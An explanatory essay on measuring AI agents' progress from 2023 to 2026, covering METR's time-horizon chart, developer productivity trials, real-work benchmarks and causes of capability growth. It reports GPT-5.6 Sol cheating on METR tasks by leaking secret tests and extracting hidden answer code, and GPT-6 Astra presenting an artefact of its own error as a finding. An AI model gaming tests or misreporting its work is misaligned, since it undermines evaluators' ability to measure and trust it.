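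| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold or 17-fold |

(METR had no new measurements for the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old horizons in both columns. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake that affected its horizons, so these doubling times are not its last word.)

METR had added 73 tasks and revised 53 others, so just over half of the tasks in the new suite were new or altered. These changes raised the estimated growth since 2024 from tenfold a year to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so track a slightly different trend, but it considers the new suite better overall. Both suites show much faster growth since 2024 than before. That acceleration seems well established, though the exact rate of growth is not. Reinforcement learning is one proposed cause of the acceleration.

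### How the failures changed

A longer horizon could come from more knowledge, fewer mistakes or better recovery from mistakes. To find out which, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1.

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
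| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

AutoGPT became notorious in 2023 for repeating failed actions. Such repetition caused 39% of GPT-4's failures but only 6% of o1's, a big difference even for such small samples. The two sets of failures are not quite comparable, because o1 solved more of the tasks and failed on harder ones. If anything, that makes the drop more impressive, since harder tasks offer more chances to get stuck.

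But half of o1's failures happened because the model stopped working on the task too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's.

Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents still struggled when they got no feedback on whether a step had worked, or when they had to seek out information that the task didn't supply.

### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the task suite was almost too easy to measure the models' progress. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and found that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably.

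A simplified calculation gives an idea of why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Suppose a suite has 19 long tasks, all of eight hours, and a model solves 60% of them. With $\beta=1$, its horizon is

$$8\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}=12\text{ hours}$$

With only 19 tasks, though, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 82%, which corresponds to horizons of 5 to 36 hours. Small differences in success rate have a larger effect near the top of the curve, where going from 80% to 90% adds 40 hours to the horizon, compared with four hours for going from 50% to 60%.

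METR responded in May 2026 by marking every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable, the same day it added Claude Mythos Preview. A month earlier, Lee (2026) had warned in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. Cotra did not take the 12-hour measurement for Opus 4.6 literally either, and pointed out that agents had completed some very well-specified projects, such as the C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. The measured horizon was probably too low for such work.

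Cheating caused a second problem. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold, though it noted that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often models cheat.

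METR's estimate of the horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on whether it scored the exploits in those runs as failures or successes. That 25-fold range is more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress even at the recent rate. Neither end is obviously right, because a model that cheats has not done the task, but the run doesn't show whether it could have done it honestly.

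### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 takes up as much space as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, asked whether the two steps are equally hard. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks, using the equation

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

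where $\alpha$ is the model's ability and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line, so each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, requiring only that longer tasks never count as easier.

The result was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task was hardly harder for a model than a two-minute one. A small improvement in ability can therefore raise a model's success rate above 50% on nearly all of these tasks at once, which moves its horizon from a few minutes to half an hour. Their version was also better than METR's at predicting results that they had left out of the fit, which is a good reason to take the flat stretch seriously.

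The leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. That part of the rise was probably a smaller achievement than it looks on the chart. But the flat stretch can't explain the horizon's rise from one hour to about twelve in the year to February 2026, which happened entirely above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

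*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more general objection that claims of exponential or slowing AI progress need a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. No measure of AI capability has this property, so a straight line on one chart could be a curve on another. The objection is correct, and it limits what anyone can conclude about whether capability in general is accelerating. It matters less for the narrower claim that models now complete much longer software tasks than they did a year ago, because that claim doesn't depend on the steps being equal.

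Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task's recorded time were twice its true length, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people, however, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because people who fail would have needed longer to finish.

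An error that grows with task length would change the trend, and such an error is harder to rule out while the times for most long tasks are estimates. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times and its times for short tasks were right, one of the recent doublings would not be real. ErnestScribbler raises a possible bias in the other direction. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

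### Whose hours, and what kind of work

According to METR's results page, a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work by itself, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agents that built the C compiler ran for two weeks, but that figure is their running time, not the time a person would need. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

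How long a task takes also depends heavily on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repairs from METR's own software and compared their times with those of its maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, and less often than the maintainers' times predicted. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of work for someone who already knew the project. The sample was small, so this range is only a rough guide, but METR recommends thinking of its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelancer.

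Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to how people use the chart. Posts that share it often imply that models will soon replace a large share of office workers, but the chart's tasks come from software engineering. METR agrees that this conclusion doesn't follow. It says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because experienced workers have context that METR's contractors lacked, horizons differ greatly between fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

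Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of this objection. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the task or resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both groups, with no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. METR later found that agents also scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did. The critics are therefore right that the headline horizons are too long for ordinary work. These results don't settle whether models are improving more slowly at ordinary work, because even METR's messier tasks could be scored automatically.

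The gap may be large. Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 41 times Google's.

### The November 2026 update

METR's next revision addressed the shortage of long tasks and the lack of messy ones. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reported results from a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They focused on abilities that matter for automating AI research.

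The longer tasks gave the chart room to grow again. GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which credits The Information for both figures. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, against about 3.3-fold for the seven months in the first paper. (Some news reports gave four months as the original chart's rate, which is wrong.)

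The two figures fit together reasonably well. Starting from o3's two-hour horizon in April 2025, doubling every 3.6 months would give about 53 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was in use. Doubling every seven months would give about 11 hours. This check is rough because the two horizons come from different suites. The new rate is almost the same as the one METR had found for models since 2024 on its first suite, so the update looks more like confirmation that the faster pace has lasted than evidence of a further acceleration in 2026.

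The human times for the new tasks are estimates that rely partly on judgement, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive. The work-week figure is therefore stronger evidence that models have moved well beyond the old 16-hour limit than that their horizon is 40 hours and not 25 or 60.

METR had already started to use different kinds of tests. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, which has an easily measured result. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated, where no program can check which rating is right.

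Models did worse on work of this second kind in the November update. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is consistent with staff finding none of the evaluations useful if a design can be competent but still not worth using.

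This gap is to be expected when models are trained with checkable rewards. Tasks that a program can mark are also the easiest to include in a benchmark, so automatically scored benchmarks tend to measure the abilities that training has improved most. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

Nobody can yet draw a reliable trend line for hard-to-verify tasks. An expert must judge every result, and a verdict of "borderline" has no obvious place on a chart measured in hours. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects such trends to remain difficult to establish.

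## 2025 to 2026: how agents perform in real work

In July 2025, four months after introducing the time horizon, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to do work on their own projects when they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor. This seemed to conflict with METR's time-horizon chart, which showed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of hour-long software tasks.

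### Two trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 16 open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in.

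| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after it | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect might have been very small. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed in, which is a good reason to distrust people's own reports of how much faster AI makes them.

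In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite result from an earlier trial at Google. They gave 96 engineers a complex programming task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The two results are compatible because Google's engineers worked on a task set by the researchers, while METR's developers worked on code they knew very well, where a model had less to add. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of their setting that might have contributed to the slowdown, including project size and quality standards.

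METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks from 143 projects (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

These figures suggest that AI had started to save time, although both later intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust the figures, because by then many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks by hand, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours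 with AI but 20 by hand.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold a few tasks that AI speeds up greatly. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.8 with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 56 hours to about 36, a saving of 35%. If the developer withholds the long task, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

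Other problems were harder to correct. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't easily report how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup and that developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, deliberately used assumptions that favoured a large effect and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

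In a May survey, METR (2026) asked respondents separately how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced. The distinction is useful because people with agents may take on different work, including some that would not be worth doing by hand. But METR warns that people have trouble answering complicated quantitative questions accurately, as its first trial had shown.

### Tests built from paid work

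These trials measured people working with AI. Other researchers gave a model whole professional tasks to do and compared the results with what a person had produced.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built from their own work. The benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and OpenAI released 220 of its tasks. Other professionals compared each model's work with a human's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the human or better in 47.6% of the comparisons. Scores had been rising roughly linearly, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

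Also in October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test with a very different result. It used 240 finished freelance projects from 23 fields. Agents received the client's brief and files, and people judged whether their work was at least as acceptable as the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% had poor quality and 35.7% had incomplete deliverables. Half a year later the best score was still under 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. That score is older than the models of autumn 2026, so it is weak evidence about what current agents can do.

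Models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but on almost none of the freelance projects, partly because the two tests define a task differently. A GDPval task usually asks for one deliverable and supplies the materials. A freelance project may need several pieces that all have to be good enough and fit together. If an agent gets each of five pieces right 48% of the time, and failures are independent, it gets all five right only 2.5% of the time. Many of the freelance projects also involved design, video or 3D files, which the agents of 2025 handled badly.

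Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. In the first attempt, in early 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand several of his regular tasks to models, which failed all of them. The group then built a larger set of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the models by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

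In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. They warned that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work from an employee.

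The November round tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

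The result of zero tasks slightly understates how much of Epoch's work models can do. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always be those that models fail. The scores therefore cover the harder part of the work at one small organisation. If the two rounds are comparable, a rise from 65% to 82% within a month would be fast progress on that work.

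### OpenAI's records of its own researchers

The first instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports on much larger samples of ordinary delegated work, from the company's own research staff. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used over $600 worth of model output a day at list prices. Researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than in January, but agents still did very little of the high-level planning.

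OpenAI used another agent to estimate how often the agents succeeded, since running time doesn't measure this. The second agent judged whether each task had succeeded, where there was evidence of the outcome, and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of these groups.

The September figures left out every task with an uncertain outcome. For example, if 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 40 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. The classifier can also be wrong about a task's result or how long a person would have needed.

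Many of the successes also required help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the band from four to eight hours. (Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that took agents four to eight hours, but the hours are estimates of human time.)

A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) followed on 18 November. With an updated method, OpenAI estimated how often agents succeeded without any human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

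| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The unassisted success rate is a strict measure because it excludes every task in which researchers had to correct the agent. If 60 of 100 tasks succeed but researchers had to correct the agent in 33 of them, the unassisted rate is only 27%. An agent that needs one correction during an afternoon's work may still have saved the user most of that time.

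OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. Success varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. If a team delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a fifth of its tasks to three fifths, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents stayed the same.

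The bias could also run the other way, because people tend to try harder tasks as their tools improve, and researchers did so in OpenAI's September data. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this effect. Within seven months, the success rate doubled in one length band and nearly tripled in the other. The models improved greatly in that time, so better agents probably account for much of the rise.

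Researchers seem to value agents even though the agents fail more than half of these tasks. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent, given a hypothetical choice, would give up 40% of the people on their team in return for three months' use of frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). In interviews, however, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

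### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in November that such data contradict the most influential charts of AI progress. He compared the horizons these data imply with those expected from benchmarks. He took the real-work data from OpenAI's November report and the document that Google published with Gemini 4 Argon. He calculated the benchmark horizons by converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to METR's scale.

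At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the real-work horizons for the same models. For the leading model on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply that, in real work, agents completed tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google 80% of the time. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

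The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the steepness, so two points are enough to fix it. Placing the bands at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, gives:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in the two bands, but the October one is close to Naam's. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but faster than its original estimate of seven months. The 50% and 80% horizons diverge because the fitted curve became flatter, with success depending less on task length than in March. One would expect a flatter curve if many of the remaining failures had little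 to do with task length.

Naam lists three objections to his argument, one of which is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. The gap would probably be about as large with another measure, because METR's own results show a similar gap. In its November update, METR put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about a work week. For earlier models METR tested, the 80% horizon was a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. The same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, roughly 33 to 50 times Naam's 12 minutes.

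Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents can do. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published anything as detailed. Epoch's November test gives the objection some support, since Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on real tasks despite their similar index scores. But a lead by Anthropic wouldn't explain the ratio of 33, which involves only OpenAI's models. The Rundown AI reported Anthropic's estimate that the share of its AI research and development that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. That figure can't be converted into a horizon, because "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

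The third objection, impossible tasks, has more force. Some of the requests that people make at work cannot succeed as given, because the data is missing or the idea was wrong to begin with. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, whereas a record of real work includes whatever people asked for. Even a modest share of impossible tasks has a drastic effect on the 80% horizon. Here is a model with a two-hour horizon and the same steepness as in the earlier example of METR's curve ($\beta=1$):

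| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 15% | 84 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only on very short tasks. If 20% are impossible, no model or person could score above 80%. To separate failures caused by the agents from those caused by impossible requests, OpenAI would have to measure how often its researchers complete the same kinds of tasks themselves.

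Time estimates also depend on who does the work. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make repairs to METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time an experienced researcher would need, and METR's are closer to a new hire's, this alone could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap.

Naam is therefore right that a horizon on METR's chart is much longer than the tasks a company can expect an agent to finish. But the ratios do not show that the benchmark measurements are wrong by a factor of 33, since they also reflect impossible requests and different ways of counting human hours. His evidence about how fast horizons grow casts more doubt on the extrapolations than his evidence about how long they are, because a constant difference in how people count hours would not slow the trend. However, the growth evidence covers only a few months, during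 which the mix of tasks was changing.

### From a benchmark to a job

Before a model starts a benchmark task, someone has already done part of the job. Epoch AI's review of benchmarks based on economic value describes APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment-banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task consists of a prompt, a set of files and applications, and a grading guide. Many of the files are irrelevant, which makes the test more realistic, but a professional has still defined the question, gathered the materials and written down what a good answer contains.

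In a job, much of this is unstated. The developers in METR's first trial had five years of experience with their projects and knew things about them that weren't written down. A new employee also lacks this knowledge but learns it over months, while an agent that starts each session with an empty context has only the notes that people or earlier sessions left. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results on GDPval, so part of the gap may close as companies document their work and connect agents to it, though this also takes effort.

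Good work also has qualities that tests don't check. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might confirm that the experiment ran and that the report contained figures, but only someone who understood the experiment would see that the main conclusion was an artefact of the output limit. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, the model included so much information that the graphic was hard to read. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that depend on judgement or on picking up a pattern from examples.

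Someone therefore has to review the output, and this can cost as much as the agent saves. Call the time a person needs for the whole task $T$, the time to brief the agent $b$, and the time to review its work $r$. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the person does the task by hand whenever it fails, delegation saves time on average when

$$b+r+(1-p)\,T<T,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{b+r}{T}$$

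The success rate an agent needs therefore depends on how long the task is compared with the effort of handing it over and checking it:

| Time by hand | Briefing and review | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 25% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50% |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 75% |

With these invented times, an agent that succeeds on 46% of four-hour tasks cuts the average time by 21%, to 3 hours 10 minutes. This may be why OpenAI's researchers want to keep agents that fail so often. In practice the saving could be larger, because people can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, and can do other work while the agent runs.

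An expert who knows the code has a smaller $T$ but must review the agent's work just as carefully. On the one-hour task in the table, an agent that succeeded 31% of the time would make the expert 19% slower, the same slowdown as in METR's first trial. The match is a coincidence, because Becker and colleagues did not measure their tasks this way, but the example shows that an agent can do a useful share of someone's tasks and still slow them down.

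The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, which gets harder as people run more agents. According to The Rundown AI, by October OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Nobody can read all of that output closely. Another model can do the review, which works well when there are tests to run. This is riskier for work that depends on judgement, because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

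## What drove the change from 2023 to 2026

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, the tasks that the best models could complete half the time grew from a few minutes long to about a work week. Five causes contributed. Developers used more computing power for training and found algorithms and data that got more out of it. They added reinforcement learning after pretraining, the next-token training that produces a base model. Models also used more inference compute per task and worked in better scaffolds with better tools.

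Nobody can divide the credit exactly among the causes, because the effect of each depends on the others. In OpenAI's AIME results for o1, for example, taking a majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 4 points, and switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised it by 65. Doing both raised it by 74, about five more than the sum of the two gains, and there is no right way to divide those five points between the two changes. The 65-point gain also has more than one cause, since o1 was trained differently and wrote far more tokens per answer.

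### Training compute and efficiency

Effective compute combines the first two causes in one number. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, it is training compute $C$ times the "compute multipliers" $M$ that researchers find by improving algorithms and architectures:

$$E=C\times M$$

If a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, $M$ doubles. Better training data can also raise $M$, so estimates of $M$ usually include its effect.

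The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain a year. Multiplying these two annual rates gives the first row below.

| | Compute | Efficiency | Effective compute |
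|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs, per year | 5× | 2.8× | 14× |
| Most leading models, total from March 2023 to September 2025 | under 3× | about 13× | under about 40× |

The second row is there because the largest runs did not produce the best models. Epoch found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If the efficiency estimate is roughly right, better methods and data mattered more than bigger final runs in that period. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval for the halving time of 5 to 14 months, but even a 14-month halving time gives more than a fourfold gain over the period. The estimate also rests mostly on models from before 2023.

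Hardware contributed more than the size of the final training runs suggests, because researchers also need computing power to find better methods. Epoch concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

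### A bigger model against a reasoning model

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a test of scaling up pretraining alone. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the training over several clusters. Users paid $150 per million output tokens, ten times the price of GPT-4o.

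OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 38% on SWE-bench Verified. The larger pretraining run helped, and the mathematics gain would have looked large in 2023. But o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model released four weeks earlier, scored 87.3% and 61% on the same benchmarks, so GPT-4.5 was disappointing for its price. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

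DeepSeek's models make a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek built both V3 and R1 on the same base model and released them 25 days apart, and only R1 had the long reinforcement-learning run on checkable answers. On Epoch's index of overall capability (explained below), the scores were:

| Model | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | 124.1–130.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
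| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 141.5 | 138.6–142.8 |

The extra training raised DeepSeek's score by 6.6 points. That put R1 level with GPT-4.5 or slightly ahead, though R1 used a small fraction of GPT-4.5's training compute. R1 also writes much longer answers, so some of the gain comes from inference compute.

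OpenAI drew the same conclusion. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, although Epoch thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT model had used less than its predecessor, and each whole-numbered generation had used about 100 times as much as the last. According to Epoch, developers spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training for most earlier models, and the new methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training with the new methods could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

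The best available estimate is that reinforcement learning, when it was new, let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the computing power for pretraining. Epoch calls this estimate rough because the data was limited and the size of the reduction depends on the benchmark. OpenAI could presumably have gained even more by giving GPT-4.5 the same training, but Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power to experiment on so large a model, and faced pressure from competitors to release something.

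### Inference compute and scaffolds

Giving a fixed model more inference compute improves its performance by a fairly small and predictable amount. The o3 preview, for example, gained about five points on ARC-AGI for each tenfold increase in compute. Training models to use long chains of thought had a bigger effect, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of that effect came from training and how much from inference.

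The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference deserves most of the credit for recent progress. If so, that progress depended partly on a higher price per answer, and it should slow when users are no longer willing to pay. But some newer evidence suggests that the gains don't come only from using more compute. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 performs about as well as its predecessor with 26% fewer compute steps on average, because it wastes less effort on dead ends. Among GPT-6 Astra's good runs on the ARC-AGI-3 games, the one at maximum effort cost the least.

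At any one moment, changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the model. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's score on SWE-bench Lite rose from 2.7% to 18.0% when only the scaffold changed. Over longer periods, better models account for more of the improvement. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was under 1% in March 2026, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2% in the standard scaffold. By comparison, the best adapter added 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score. The effects of models and scaffolds have also become harder to separate, because developers now train models in the kinds of environments and with the kinds of tools the models will later use.

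### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To put many benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from educational testing in which each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each test $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a steepness $a_j$. The expected score is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in METR's curve. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

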